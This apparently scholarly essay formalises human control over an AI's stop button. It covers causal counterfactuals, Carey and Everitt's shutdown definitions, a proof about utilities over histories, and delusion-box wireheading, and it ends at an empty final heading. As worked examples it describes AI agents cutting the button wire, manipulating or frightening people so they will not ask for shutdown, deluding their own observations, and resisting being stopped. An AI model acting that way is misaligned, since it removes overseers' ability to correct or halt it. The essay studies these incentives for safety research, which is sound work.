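# Expressing control and counterfactual relations in utility functions for AI agents

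## What does it mean for a person to control an outcome?

AI safety researchers have long asked how a person can keep control of a capable system, and the simplest example is the power to switch it off. A person controls whether an AI stops when it would stop if she wanted it to and would keep running if she wanted that instead. She has only one of these wishes at a time, so control depends partly on what would have happened if she had wanted something else. Researchers usually model the AI as an agent that chooses actions to score well on a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to each way events may turn out. An ordinary utility function scores only what did happen, which makes it hard to include the person's control in it.

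Suppose two AIs run all day in separate offices, each with a stop button on a desk. The button works in one office, but in the other its wire broke last week and nobody has noticed. Both people in charge are happy to let their AI work, so neither presses the button. A log of the day would record exactly the same actions in both offices, even though only the person with the working button could have stopped her AI at any moment.

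### The basic terms

A state describes the world at one time, including what the person wants, whether the button is down, and what the AI is doing. A history is the sequence of states and actions in one run, such as a working day. An observation history contains only what the AI perceived and did, and the AI doesn't perceive everything in the states. A policy is a rule that gives the AI's action in every situation it could face, including situations that never arise. The AIs in the two offices can have the same policy ("halt when the stop signal arrives, otherwise carry on") and the same history, provided the states leave out the condition of the wire.

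Agents mostly have to choose without knowing what will follow. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out when numbers can represent such choices. Treat each option as a lottery, a list of outcomes with a probability for each. Their axioms put four requirements on an agent's preferences among lotteries:

- Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries, if only to find them equally good.
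- Transitivity: if it ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, it ranks A at least as high as C.
- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble between A and C to a gamble at the same odds between B and C, whatever C may be.

When an agent's preferences meet all four axioms, there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility, which is the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. The function is unique apart from the choice of a zero point and a unit. The axioms do not limit what can count as an outcome.

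The probabilities in that average need some care. Judea Pearl (2021), in *Causation and Decision Theory*, writes the expected utility of an action x as

EU(x) = Σ_y P_x(y) U(y),

where U(y) is the utility of outcome y and P_x(y) is the probability that y would follow if the agent did x. This differs from the conditional probability P(y | x), which is the probability of y among the cases where x occurs. With the conditional probability in the formula, as Pearl notes, patients would stay away from the doctor to lower their chance of being seriously ill, and people would tamper with barometers to prevent storms.

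A structural causal model supplies the right probabilities. Its equations determine each variable from its direct causes and background noise, which represents everything the equations do not describe explicitly. An intervention, written do(X = x), sets a variable from outside by replacing the equation for X with the constant x and leaving the other equations unchanged. A counterfactual outcome, which statisticians call a potential outcome, is the value a variable would take under a given intervention with the background noise unchanged, so it concerns this particular day and not days in general. The philosopher David Lewis had explained counterfactual statements in terms of the possible world closest to the actual one. Pearl objects that people may judge closeness differently, while they understand causal statements in much the same way.

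To represent an agent, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt use a structural causal influence model in *Human Control* (2023). This variant of the structural causal model adds the agent's decisions but leaves them without equations. A policy supplies those equations, which makes the model an ordinary structural causal model.

### The button as a causal model

Five variables are enough for the offices. H is the person's wish, B the button, G the signal that reaches the AI, A the AI's action and O the outcome. The wish and the condition of the wire come from the background noise. The rest follows from these equations:

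- B = pressed if H = stop, and up otherwise.
- G = on if B = pressed and the wire is sound, and off otherwise.
- A = π(G), where π is the AI's policy: halt if the signal is on, continue if it is off.
- O = stop if A = halt, and run otherwise.

On the day in question, H = run in both offices, so the button stays up, the signal stays off, the AI continues, and O = run. If we intervene with do(H = stop) and recompute the equations, the person presses the button in both offices. In the office with the working wire, the signal comes on and the AI halts, so O(H = stop) = stop. In the other office, the signal stays off and the AI continues, so O(H = stop) = run.

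The person has control over the outcome, in the sense that matters here, when both of these hold:

O(H = stop) = stop and O(H = run) = run.

A person has a control relation to an outcome if the outcome would follow her wish, whichever wish she had. With two possible wishes, this relation can be written as two equations, one for each wish. She has only one of those wishes on a given day, so observing the outcome can confirm only the equation for that wish. The other equation is a claim about something that did not happen.

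Whether the person has control depends partly on the AI's policy. If we replace π with a policy that ignores the signal, she loses control even though her wire is sound. She would also lose control if the AI itself cut the wire at nine in the morning. For a given background, the definition is all-or-nothing. If nobody knows whether the wire is sound, we can use the probability that both equations hold. There are also graded measures of a person's power, which likewise build on the all-or-nothing definition.

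With two wishes and two outcomes, the outcome can depend on the wish in exactly four ways.

| Pattern | O(H = stop) | O(H = run) | Wish and outcome agree while she wants it to run | The wish influences the outcome | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the wish | stop | run | yes | yes | yes |
| Always runs | run | run | yes | no | no |
| Always stops | stop | stop | no | no | no |
| Reverses the wish | run | stop | no | yes | no |

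The dead button belongs in the row "always runs", because the AI runs whatever the person wants. On a day when she wants it to run, everything happens just as it would in the row "follows the wish". Agreement between wish and outcome is therefore a poor sign of control, and a year of agreement is no better evidence than a day if her wish never changes in that year.

Correlation is more informative when the wish varies, but it can still mislead. Suppose the person wants the AI to stop in the evenings, which make up a third of the hours on record, and to run at all other times. Her stop button doesn't work, but a timer she doesn't know about stops the AI every evening and restarts it afterwards. Wish and outcome agree perfectly over hundreds of changes, so P(O = stop | H = stop) = 1. But P(O = stop | do(H = stop)) = 1/3, because if we set her wish to "stop" at a random hour, the AI is stopped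 only if that hour falls in the evening. The control relation never holds, since she could not have stopped the AI at noon or kept it running at nine in the evening. A person can also have full control without any correlation, as in the office with the intact wire, where the wish never varies.

Causal influence comes closer, and is necessary for control but not sufficient. Carey (2024) observes in his doctoral thesis, *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, that when people call a system controllable, they presumably mean that the overseer's instructions have some causal effect on what it does. Control requires such an effect because the outcome must differ between the person's two possible wishes. But if the AI always does the opposite of what she wants, her wish influences the outcome as strongly as anything could, and she still never gets what she wants.

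A person can control an AI with a reversed button once she knows about the reversal. If she learns that pressing the button means "run", she will leave it unpressed when she wants the AI to stop. The equation for B then changes, and the outcome follows her wish again. This is a reason to define control in terms of her wish rather than the button. She can't make the same correction if the AI detects her wish itself and does the opposite.

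### Sen and Pettit on getting what one would have chosen

Economists and philosophers arrived at a similar pair of conditions by thinking about liberty. In 1970, the economist Amartya Sen published a theorem that no rule for combining individual preferences into a social choice can accept every set of preferences, respect unanimity and also leave at least two people "decisive" over something in their private sphere. Critics then asked what it takes to be decisive. In *Liberty as Control* (1982), Sen directly addressed the link between liberty and control.

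In *Capability and Freedom*, the philosopher Philip Pettit (2001) distinguishes two readings of what makes a person decisive. On the narrow reading, she must do the choosing herself (direct control). On the broad reading, it is enough that what she would have chosen, had she had the choice, determines what happens (indirect control). Sen took the broad reading. He wrote in 1983 that social choice theory compares "what emerges with what a person would have chosen". His example is an unconscious patient who is known to object to a certain treatment. Her doctors withhold it, although they think it would improve her chances, and Sen considers her liberty well served. He used the word "control" only for direct choosing, and so concluded that liberty is more than control. A control relation as defined above includes both kinds, because the equations do not depend on who carries out the person's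 wish.

Sen also saw how easily economic theory leaves this out. Standard consumer theory values a budget set, the range of things a person can afford, by the one bundle she picks from it. As Sen (1987) points out in *Freedom of Choice*, this implies that she would be just as well off if every other bundle vanished. He also distinguishes the extent of a person's freedom from its importance to her well-being. The same distinction applies to control of an AI, since two people may agree that the woman with the broken wire has no control but disagree about how much she has lost. In Sen's terms, her negative freedom is intact because nobody prevents her from pressing the button, but her positive freedom, what she can actually bring about, does not include stopping the AI.

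Pettit accepts Sen's broad reading but adds that a person's preference is decisive only if she gets the result because she prefers it. He splits this into two requirements. Her preference must be decisive independently of its content, so that she would get A if she preferred A and B if she preferred B, which is the control relation. It must also be decisive independently of context, and in particular must not depend on the favour of someone powerful who could withdraw it at will.

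His later work generalises the point. *A Question for Tomorrow* (Pettit, 2012) argues that freedom requires every door to be open, including doors the person will almost certainly never try, and that it is not enough for doors to be open in proportion to the chance that she pushes on them. Pettit finds the same structure in love, honesty and respect, and calls all of these "robustly demanding", meaning that they require a benefit in the actual world and across a range of possible ones.

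In *Restating the claims* (2018), a reply to critics, Pettit reconciles that with expected utility, which gives unlikely cases little weight. He thinks it makes sense to improve the odds against natural hazards, as people do when they get vaccinated. Against another person's will, he thinks it makes sense to want security rather than just better odds, which is why people are glad of the law's protection even among friends. He adds that one can still maximise the expected provision of such goods. The robustness is part of what one values, and one can then apply ordinary averaging to it. I think this reconciliation is right, though it leaves open whether an agent could have coherent preferences over goods of this kind.

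### Hard cases

Suppose the person has broken her leg and cannot reach the button. The AI can tell from what she says that she wants it to stop, so it presses the button for her. Both equations hold even though she did not press the button herself, as long as the AI would have left it alone had she wanted the AI to keep running. As with Sen's patient, it seems right to say that she controls the outcome. It would be different if the AI pressed the button at five o'clock because its task was done and she happened to want it off by then, since her wish would not be the reason it stopped.

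The person's control now depends on the AI's own conduct, which may still trouble readers. Pettit would say that she depends on the AI's favour. The definition holds the AI's policy fixed and covers only what follows from it, which is reasonable when we are choosing which policy to give the AI. But it does not guarantee that she would keep control under a different policy. For that, she needs a way to affect the outcome that does not depend on the AI's decisions, such as a plug she can pull.

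Suppose a third party, the company's owner, would cancel any attempt to stop the AI but has no objection to its running. The person wants it to run all day, so the owner never interferes and she gets what she wants. By the definition she still has no control, since O(H = stop) = run. Pettit allows that in common usage such a person may get the result "freely", but he gives a good reason not to build a theory on that usage. If a satisfied wish were enough, a prisoner could make himself free by coming to prefer prison. Likewise, the woman with the dead button could gain control of her AI by resolving never to want it stopped.

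In a harder version, an owner could cancel either wish but is too easy-going to do so. Both equations hold, so the person has a control relation, but on Pettit's account she falls short of freedom. The two verdicts differ because they cover different ranges of circumstances. If the owner's mood is a variable in the model and the equations must hold for each of its values, she no longer has control either. The range must still have limits, and Pettit himself leaves out circumstances in which weightier reasons intervene or the other party loses the capacity to act. A claim of control therefore needs to specify the background conditions across which it is supposed to hold.

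Manipulation is the most awkward case for this definition. Suppose the AI uses false reports to persuade the person that stopping it would be a disaster. She would otherwise have wanted it to stop, but now she wants it to run. Her button still works. The intervention do(H = stop) removes the equation for H, which describes how her wish was formed, so both equations hold and she has full control under the definition.

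The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* describes someone driven by a desire that endangers his health and keeps him from what he thinks he ought to be doing. No one stands in his way, so he is free if liberty is the absence of external obstacles, but unfree if it is control over one's own life. The causal model can express this difference if we add a variable, L, for the values that normally produce the wish, H. The manipulated person controls the outcome through her wish, but the outcome no longer responds to her values, because the AI has broken the link from L to H. The control relation is therefore best read as covering only the path from wish to outcome, and a separate condition has to protect the wish itself.

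### Control under shutdown: Carey and Everitt's definitions

Carey and Everitt provide such a condition, along with several others, in a formal account of shutdown. Their running example is a chatbot trained to maximise the time a user spends talking to it. The chatbot can shape the conversation so that the user never asks it to stop, and if she does ask, it can open a new chat window and continue the conversation.

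The general model has five steps. The AI makes an early decision, the person makes or withholds a request to shut down, the AI makes a later decision, the system shuts down or does not, and the person ends up with some utility U. In the model's original notation, S = 0 means shutdown and H = 0 means a request to shut down. Since H already stands for the wish here, this report uses Q for the request. The wish and the request need separate symbols because a person may be unable to request what she wishes, like the woman with the broken leg who cannot press the button.

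Obedience is the condition P(S = 0 | do(Q = 0)) = 1, meaning the AI is certain to shut down if someone sets the request to "shut down". It implies a weaker condition, obedience on distribution, which is P(S ≠ 0, Q = 0) = 0, meaning there is no chance that a request occurs and the AI fails to shut down. In the example of the offices, if the woman with the dead button is certain never to press it, her AI is obedient on distribution because she never makes a request for it to ignore. But it is not obedient, because it keeps running under do(Q = 0).

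The person has to make the right requests. She is vigilant if she requests shutdown whenever her information and the AI's actual policy together imply that letting the AI proceed has lower expected utility than shutting it down. She can also request shutdown in other cases and still be vigilant. An AI ensures vigilance if its conduct leaves her vigilant with probability one. The chatbot that misleads its user into staying does not ensure vigilance.

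An AI could still make itself indispensable, so that even a vigilant person would never dare to switch it off. Carey and Everitt therefore add caution, which requires that the expected utility of shutdown be at least zero, where zero stands for a neutral result. They call a policy "shutdown instructable" if it is obedient, ensures vigilance and is cautious, and they prove that such a policy gives the person non-negative expected utility. Whenever proceeding would be worse than shutdown, the vigilant person requests shutdown and the obedient AI complies. In all other cases, proceeding is at least as good as shutdown. Her expected utility is therefore at least as high as if the AI always shut down, which is at least zero because the policy is cautious.

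They contrast this with shutdown alignment, where the AI shuts down whenever proceeding would be worse for the person, whether or not she asks. A chatbot can be shutdown aligned without the user having control. Under one of their policies, "manipulate-invert", the chatbot manipulates the user and then does the reverse of what she requests, but still shuts down whenever her values call for it.

Carey and Everitt test for this difference using non-obstruction, an idea from the AI researcher Alex Turner. An AI is non-obstructive if it would still serve the person after she changed her mind. Formally, she must do at least as well as under shutdown when her utility function and behaviour are replaced with new ones. Manipulate-invert fails this test because, if the user comes to care only about being obeyed, her expected utility is −1, compared with 0 under shutdown. Carey and Everitt prove that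 a policy is obedient and ensures vigilance exactly when it is non-obstructive under every such change that preserves vigilance. The equivalence does not cover caution, so a non-obstructive AI may still make itself indispensable.

These definitions differ in what they suppose to be otherwise.

| Definition | What it requires | What the intervention changes |
|---|---|---|
| Obedience | Certain shutdown if the request is set to "shut down" | The request |
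| Obedience on distribution | No actual request goes unheeded | Nothing |
| Vigilance | A request whenever shutdown would be better | Whether the AI shuts down |
| Caution | Shutdown would be no worse than neutral | Whether the AI shuts down |
| Shutdown alignment | Actual shutdown whenever shutdown would be better | Whether the AI shuts down |
| Non-obstruction | No worse than shutdown after a change of mind | Values and behaviour, and whether the AI shuts down |

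Only obedience on distribution uses no counterfactuals. Vigilance, caution and shutdown alignment compare what happens with what would happen under shutdown, but they never vary the person's instruction. Obedience and non-obstruction do vary it, and they come closest to a control relation. Strictly, obedience is a statement about the probability of shutdown under one intervention, not about any particular day. But it requires that probability to be one, so the AI would shut down on request under every set of background conditions that has any chance of occurring, including today's.

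Obedience is only half of a control relation. An AI that always shuts down immediately, regardless of what anyone wants, is perfectly obedient, but a person who wants it to run can't make it run. This asymmetry suits Carey and Everitt's goal of guaranteeing against harm, because caution makes shutdown a safe fallback. Control over whether the AI stops or runs also requires the other equation, O(H = run) = run, which means that the AI runs if the person wants it to.

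## Why do utilities over states and histories miss control?

A control relation depends on what would happen under each of the person's two possible wishes, but a history records only what followed from the wish she had. A utility function over histories therefore receives at most half of the relevant information. How much this matters depends on whether her wish is certain, uncertain, or open to influence by the AI.

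### Equal histories, equal utility

A utility function u assigns a utility u(h) to each history h. The days in the two offices had the same history, so any such function gives them the same utility and cannot favour the office with the working button.

Utilities over states have the same limit. They assign a number to each state and then either add the numbers up, perhaps with less weight on later states, or count only the last one. Either way, a history gets a single number, so a utility over states is a restricted kind of utility over histories. The two histories would differ if the states also described the wire, but that raises other questions. Utilities over histories are also not new in work on shutdown. A commenter on the forum post *Consequentialism and corrigibility* points out that an early paper on corrigibility, an AI's readiness to accept correction, defines utility over triples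 of an action, an observation and a second action. These triples are the complete histories of the paper's three-step scenario.

The argument covers the AI's own dispositions as well as the wiring. An agent that maximises expected utility values a policy π at

U(π) = Σ_h P_π(h) u(h),

where P_π(h) is the chance that history h comes about if the agent follows π. Two policies that produce the same histories with the same chances get the same value. Suppose the wire is sound but the person is certain to want her AI to run. "Halt when the signal arrives" and "ignore the signal" then lead to the same day, and the agent has no reason to prefer the first.

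*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives a minimal example from reinforcement learning, where an agent learns to collect as much reward as it can. The environment has two states, and an agent that starts in the first never reaches the second. Someone who wants the agent to take a particular action in the second state cannot convey this through reward, because policies that differ only in that state earn the same reward.

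People's wishes are rarely certain, and uncertainty does give the button some value. If the person wants the AI to stop with chance p, and the AI would comply, a sound wire raises expected utility by

p × [u(she wants it to stop and it halts) − u(she wants it to stop and it runs)].

If the difference in brackets is 1 and p is 1 in 100, the button is worth 0.01, and an agent with this utility would cut the wire for any benefit greater than 0.01. That threshold falls towards zero as the person becomes more content with her AI. Pettit's complaint about doors that are open only in proportion to the chance that someone will push on them applies to this agent. The person has just as much control when she is unlikely to need it, but the agent has less reason to preserve it.

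### The responsiveness proof

A stronger objection to utilities over histories applies even when both wishes are likely. Suppose that with probability p the person wants the AI to stop, that otherwise she wants it to run, and that the AI cannot affect p. The AI learns her wish and then either halts or continues. A history is now a wish and a response, so the utility function has the form u(wish, response). The AI has four possible policies.

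| Policy | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Comply | p·u(stop, halt) + (1 − p)·u(run, continue) |
| Defy | p·u(stop, continue) + (1 − p)·u(run, halt) |
| Always halt | p·u(stop, halt) + (1 − p)·u(run, halt) |
| Always continue | p·u(stop, continue) + (1 − p)·u(run, continue) |

The first two policies are responsive, meaning that the AI's conduct depends on the wish. The last two are constant. Adding the first two rows gives four different terms, and adding the last two gives the same four terms in another order. Hence, for every u and every p,

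U(comply) + U(defy) = U(always halt) + U(always continue).

If both responsive policies scored higher than both constant ones, the left side would be greater than the right, so no utility of this form can rank them that way. But anyone who valued responsiveness itself would rank them that way, because they care whether the wish makes a difference, regardless of the direction.

The equation also rules out a utility that values control alone, even if control is taken to mean compliance on the grounds that nobody wants a defiant AI. Of the four policies, only "comply" gives the person control, so this utility would have to assign 1 to that policy and 0 to the other three. The equation would then become 1 + 0 = 0 + 0, which is false.

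A utility function over histories can rank complying highest, as long as it gives partial credit to the policies of always halting and always continuing. If the function assigns 1 when the AI's response matches the person's wish and 0 otherwise, and the person wants the AI to halt with probability p, then complying has an expected utility of 1, defying 0, always halting p, and always continuing 1 − p. When p is 0.01, an AI that always continues scores 0.99 while ignoring the person completely.

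Expected utility is a sum with one term for each wish she might have. The utility the agent gets from halting when she wants it to stop does not depend on what it would have done had she wanted it to run. The control relation requires both equations to hold together, but no term in the sum depends on whether both hold. Randomising does not help. If the agent halts with probability a under one wish and probability b under the other, its expected utility is still the sum of a term in a and a term in b.

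The preference for responsive policies can still be rational. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms do not specify what counts as an outcome, but the proof assumes that an outcome consists only of a wish and a response. Someone who prefers both responsive policies must be counting something else as part of the outcome.

### The same obstacle in reinforcement learning

Abel and colleagues also find this pattern, in their case by testing the "reward hypothesis". This hypothesis, which many reinforcement learning researchers accept, is that maximising the expected sum of a reward signal can express anything we mean by goals and purposes. To test it, Abel and colleagues separate the task a designer has in mind from the reward function she writes to convey it. They consider only Markov rewards, which depend on the current step (the state, the action and perhaps the next state) and not on earlier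 ones.

A task, for them, can take three forms:

- a set of acceptable policies,
- a partial ranking of policies,
- a partial ranking of trajectories, which are histories of a fixed length.

A reward function captures the task if the expected total reward, with later rewards discounted, is consistent with the designer's classification or ranking. The main theorem is that, for each of the three forms, there are tasks and environments for which no Markov reward function captures the task.

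The proof uses an environment with two states and two actions. The two acceptable policies take different actions in the two states, and the two unacceptable policies take the same action in both. If we read the states as the person's two wishes and the actions as halting and continuing, the acceptable policies are "comply" and "defy". If some reward function made both of these optimal, each action would be optimal in each state, because a Markov reward cannot make how good an action is in one state depend on the agent's choice in the other. The unacceptable policies would then be optimal too.

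A looser standard lets the acceptable policies differ in value as long as each beats every unacceptable one. The reasoning in the paper's appendix shows that this standard can't be met in this example either. An agent can get from any policy to an optimal one by changing its action in one state at a time, without losing value at any step. If it starts from the worse of the two acceptable policies, the first change produces a constant policy, which is unacceptable but at least as good. The sum in the previous section took the chances of the two wishes as fixed, but the result of Abel and colleagues holds however the agent's actions affect the next state, and for every discount factor.

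Their positive result is a procedure that decides in polynomial time whether a suitable reward function exists and returns one if it does. It works because a policy's value is linear in the rewards, with each reward weighted by how often the policy collects it. The designer's requirements therefore become linear inequalities, which standard software can solve. The same linearity made the two sums in the responsiveness proof equal.

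Abel and colleagues then used the procedure to estimate how common inexpressible tasks are. For each setting, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies in a small environment, usually with four states and three actions, and counted how many sets some reward function could capture. The share was below 100% in nearly every setting. It fell as the policies in a set became more different, though they warn that such trends may be specific to the environments they chose. We also learn little from random sets of policies about the tasks people care about. Still, "comply" and "defy" differ in every state, so they are as different as two policies can be.

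A second experiment used a task that does have a suitable reward. A simulated agent crosses a small grid with a goal in one cell and a fire in another, and each move has a 0.35 chance of slipping sideways. The acceptable policies were two very cautious ones that never step towards the fire. With the reward the procedure constructed, a standard learning algorithm quickly found one of them. With the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, averaged over 50 runs, it came close to the cautious policies but did not fully match them. The obstacle in the two-state task is therefore the lack of a suitable reward, since an ordinary learner can use one when it exists.

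### When both wishes occur in one run

Abel and colleagues deliberately leave aside rewards that depend on the whole history, but a utility over histories can express things that a Markov reward cannot. Suppose a person wants her AI to run in the morning and stop in the afternoon. The history then contains both wishes and both responses, so a utility function can assign 1 if the AI ran in the morning and stopped in the afternoon, and 0 if it did the same thing all day. The responsiveness proof does not apply to this case because it assumes that each history contains only one wish.

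Such a record is some evidence of control, though a hidden timer that happened to go off at noon would have produced the same one. A worse problem is that the utility rewards the AI for creating occasions to demonstrate its obedience. Suppose the utility is 1 for a day with two different wishes and the right response to each, and 0 for any other day. Left alone, the person changes her mind on one day in five. If the AI frightens her at lunchtime by making strange noises, she wants it to stop by the afternoon on nine days in ten. An AI that only complies averages 0.2, while one that frightens her and then complies averages 0.9.

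A comment on *Stop button: towards a causal solution*, a forum post about shutdown, describes a similar incentive. The AI in the commenter's story expects little utility from its ordinary goal but would get a fixed amount if people wanted to shut it down. It considers frightening people into wanting this, which would be an easy way to get that utility.

A utility function that rewards only changes of mind the AI did not provoke still depends on a counterfactual, because calling a change of mind unprovoked means that the person would have changed her mind without the AI's interference.

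### Paying for agreement

The most obvious remedy is to drop the demand for two different wishes and pay whenever the outcome agrees with the wish the person actually has. This is the matching utility:

M(h) = 1 if O = H in history h, and 0 otherwise.

This utility function is easy to write down, and with fixed chances it ranks complying first. But the ranking changes if the AI can influence the wish.

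Suppose that each wish has chance 0.5. When the person wants the AI to stop, her button works with chance 0.95, and when she wants it to run, it always runs. An AI that complies has an expected matching utility of

0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.975.

Now let the AI talk to her first. It is persuasive, and after the conversation she wants it to run with chance 0.99. It then complies with whatever she wants, and scores

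0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 1 = 0.9995.

The AI gains 0.0245 by changing her mind, and will do so unless persuading her reduces its utility by more than that. The formula gives the same result whether the AI uses good arguments or false reports. Two other options help to show what the matching utility measures. The AI could persuade her and then ignore her, or repair the button so that it always works.

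| What the AI does | Expected matching utility | Chance that it would stop if she wanted it to |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores her and runs | 0.5 | 0 |
| Complies | 0.975 | 0.95 |
| Persuades her, then ignores her and runs | 0.99 | 0 |
| Persuades her, then complies | 0.9995 | 0.95 |
| Repairs the button, then complies | 1 | 1 |

The third row is the most troubling because an AI that manipulates the person and then ignores her outscores one that honestly complies, even though she has no control over the manipulative AI.

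The AI slightly prefers repair in this example. But if the work of repairing the button lowers utility by more than 0.0005 and the work of persuading doesn't lower it at all, the AI prefers to persuade. After persuading the person, it has almost no reason to look after the button, because the person will so rarely want to use it. Repairing it is then worth only 0.0005, compared with 0.025 when the two wishes are equally likely.

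The general formula shows where the motive comes from. Let s be the chance that a stop wish succeeds, r the chance that a run wish succeeds, and q the chance that she ends up wanting the AI to run. A compliant AI scores

(1 − q)s + qr = s + q(r − s).

The AI gains by raising q whenever r is greater than s, so it steers her towards the wish that is easier to satisfy. If it crashed often and halted reliably, it would gain by persuading her to want it stopped. If r and s were exactly equal, it would be indifferent between persuading her and leaving her alone, which is weak protection. A designer could assign slightly more utility to satisfied stop wishes to make up the difference. But the right amount depends on r and s, and an error in either direction would again give the AI a reason to influence what she wants.

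As in the earlier case of manipulation, persuasion changes the person's wish but not the control relation. Carey and Everitt describe corrigibility as following an overseer's instructions without inappropriately influencing her, and the matching utility captures only the first part. *Stop button* aims to capture both parts by scoring what would happen if someone tried to press the button and what would happen if nobody did.

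### Any policy is optimal for some utility

A serious objection to all of this is that histories contain the agent's actions, so a utility over histories can simply reward the right actions. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) shows how to do this for any policy π. The utility at each step is 1 if the agent has just done what π prescribes and 0 otherwise. An agent that follows π then gets full utility at every step, so π is optimal. If π is the policy of complying without manipulation, this construction gives a utility over histories that makes that policy optimal.

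The objection is correct and consistent with the responsiveness proof. The proof concerns how a utility ranks all four policies, while the recipe determines only which policy ranks first. In the one-shot example, applying the recipe to "comply" gives the matching utility, under which an AI that always runs still gets 1 − p.

The more practical difficulty is that, to write down the utility, the designer must already know what an honest, compliant AI would do after every possible history, including which sentences would inform the person and which would mislead her. The utility adds nothing to that knowledge. Also, if the same sentence is harmless in one office and deceptive in another, but the recorded history is the same, the utility rewards it in both.

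Simpler versions require less knowledge but also achieve less. Suppose the AI's utility is zero if it has ever disabled the button, and otherwise a positive amount that depends on the final state. The AI will then leave the button intact. But talking the person out of pressing it doesn't count as disabling it, so the AI still gains by doing that if pressing the button would lead to a worse final state. The designer has ruled out only one way of taking away her control, and would have to list the others too.

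### Corrupted observations

The utility functions discussed so far take the true history as input, but a real agent has only its observation history, which makes the problem worse. If the AI's microphone fails and the person shouts at it to stop, its observations may be the same as on a day when she was content. A utility function over observation histories must then give both days the same score, even though her wish differed as well as her control.

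An agent can also produce such gaps on purpose. Ring and Orseau (2011) study this in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* with an imaginary device called a delusion box, which sits between the world and the agent's senses. At each step, one part of the agent's action affects the world and the other programs the box, setting how it alters what the agent observes. At first the box passes everything through unchanged.

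Three of the four ideal agents end up using the box. The reinforcement learner receives its reward as part of its observations, so it sets the box to show the maximum reward of 1. Let P be its estimate of the chance that the box exists, and r̄ the average reward it expects without using the box. Using the box is worth at least P, and leaving it alone is worth at most P·r̄ + (1 − P). The agent therefore uses the box whenever P exceeds 1/(2 − r̄), which is 2/3 when r̄ is 0.5. An agent that seeks a goal defined by its observations uses the box to fake reaching the goal sooner. An agent that seeks to predict its observations uses the box to feed itself a sequence that is easy to predict.

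Only the fourth agent, which seeks knowledge, avoids using the box constantly, because the box would keep it from learning more. Ring and Orseau offer these results as arguments rather than full proofs, and they assume the agent has explored enough to know about the box.

If an AI computes the matching utility from what it perceives, it can feed itself perceptions in which the person with the button is always contented and the machine is always running. This scores 1, more than persuading her would, and the AI can do it without saying anything to her.

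Ring and Orseau also let the environment rewrite the agent's code. In a simplified case, they argue that the best reinforcement learner with a delusion box behaves exactly like an agent whose only task is to survive. Its reward is secure as long as its program stays intact, so it only has to prevent changes to its program. If stopping the AI would end its access to the box, I expect it would resist being stopped for the same reason.

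Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, replies that the utility should depend on the world as the agent understands it. The agent first infers a model of its environment from its actions and observations together. It then computes utility from the states of that model:

u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q) u_q(h, z),

where h is the observation history, q is the most probable model given h, and z is a possible history of the model's internal states. Including actions matters because they reveal when the agent has tampered with its own senses. An agent that has told the box to show a contented person knows that what it sees is no evidence about her.

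Hibbard supports the idea with two small examples. In one, the environment has three true-or-false variables that run through a fixed cycle, except that one of them takes the wrong value with probability 0.01 at each step. The agent sees two of them and earns utility by guessing the third. It could overwrite its observations, but it doesn't, because it would then miss the random errors and guess less accurately. In the other, the agent must predict a variable that takes a new random value every fourth step. It is right 87.5% of the time if it keeps watching and 50% if it deludes itself.

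The two agents avoid deceiving themselves because they need information to earn utility. An AI that has to find out what a person wants before it can comply is in a similar position. But Hibbard acknowledges that two examples are not a general proof, and adds that in a fully predictable environment, an agent with an accurate model no longer needs to observe anything. The designer must also describe what she cares about before the agent has learned its model, and trust that the description will match something in that model.

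Hibbard's later note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (2013), compares the delusion box to a 1954 experiment in which rats pressed a bar to send current into the reward centre of their brains. Hibbard concedes that his remedy depends on an accurate model, but thinks an inaccurate one would cause simpler disasters first, much as someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair.

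An accurate model gives the agent the true history, so Hibbard's proposal deals with the delusion box but doesn't solve the earlier difficulties. If the model includes the wish, the button and the AI's behavior but not the wire, the days in the two offices still have the same history. If the chances of the two wishes are fixed, the responsive policies still add up to the same total as the constant ones.

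Persuasion also still raises the AI's expected utility, because the person really does want the AI to run afterwards, and an accurate model will reflect that. Persuasion also weakens the motive that keeps Hibbard's agents watching people. Before the conversation, knowing her wish raises the AI's expected matching utility from 0.5 to 0.975. Afterwards, knowing it raises that utility only from 0.99 to 0.9995, so an AI that has changed her mind loses little if it stops listening to her.

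## Does a richer description of the world remove the limit?

The days in the two offices had the same history only because the states left out the wire. We could include it by having each state describe the whole physical situation, including the button's circuit, the person's brain and the AI's program. If the laws of nature are fixed, such a state determines what would happen if the person wanted the AI to stop and what would happen if she wanted it to run. Whether she has control is then a function of the state, so a utility function over states can reward her having it.

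### What the full state settles

Much of this is right. The two offices now have different histories, so a utility function can prefer the office with the working button. The responsiveness proof no longer applies, because it assumed that an outcome consists only of a wish and a response. Once the state includes the AI's program, "comply" and "always continue" leave different records even on a day when the person wants the AI to run, and a utility function can assign 1 to the first and 0 to the second. So there is no proof that utilities over states miss control no matter what the states contain, and the limit always depends on how much the states describe.

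The difficulty lies in computing the function. Suppose the state has just three features: her wish (stop or run), the wire (sound or broken) and the AI's program (one of the four policies from the proof, with the signal standing in for the wish). That makes 16 states. To find out whether she has control in one of them, we would

1. change her wish to "stop", leave the wire and the program alone, and work out from the laws whether the AI stops,
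2. change her wish to "run", again leaving the rest alone, and work out whether the AI runs,
3. return 1 if the answer is yes both times, and 0 otherwise.

She has control in two of the 16 states, the ones with a sound wire and the program "comply". But the first two steps are the interventions do(H = stop) and do(H = run), so the counterfactual has only moved inside the utility function.

A designer could give the AI a table of the states in which the person has control, but whoever filled in the table would still have to do the calculation. The table would also soon become very long, since a circuit of 20 parts, each either working or broken, has more than a million possible conditions. And its entries would be wrong as soon as an electrician added a switch that the table doesn't mention.

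With real brains, even the first step is unclear, because a list of atoms doesn't show which of them make up a wish. Many different changes to her brain would make her want the AI to stop, and some of them would also make her forget where the button is. The utility function therefore needs a rule for finding the wish and changing it without disturbing anything else.

### Demski's case for utility over events

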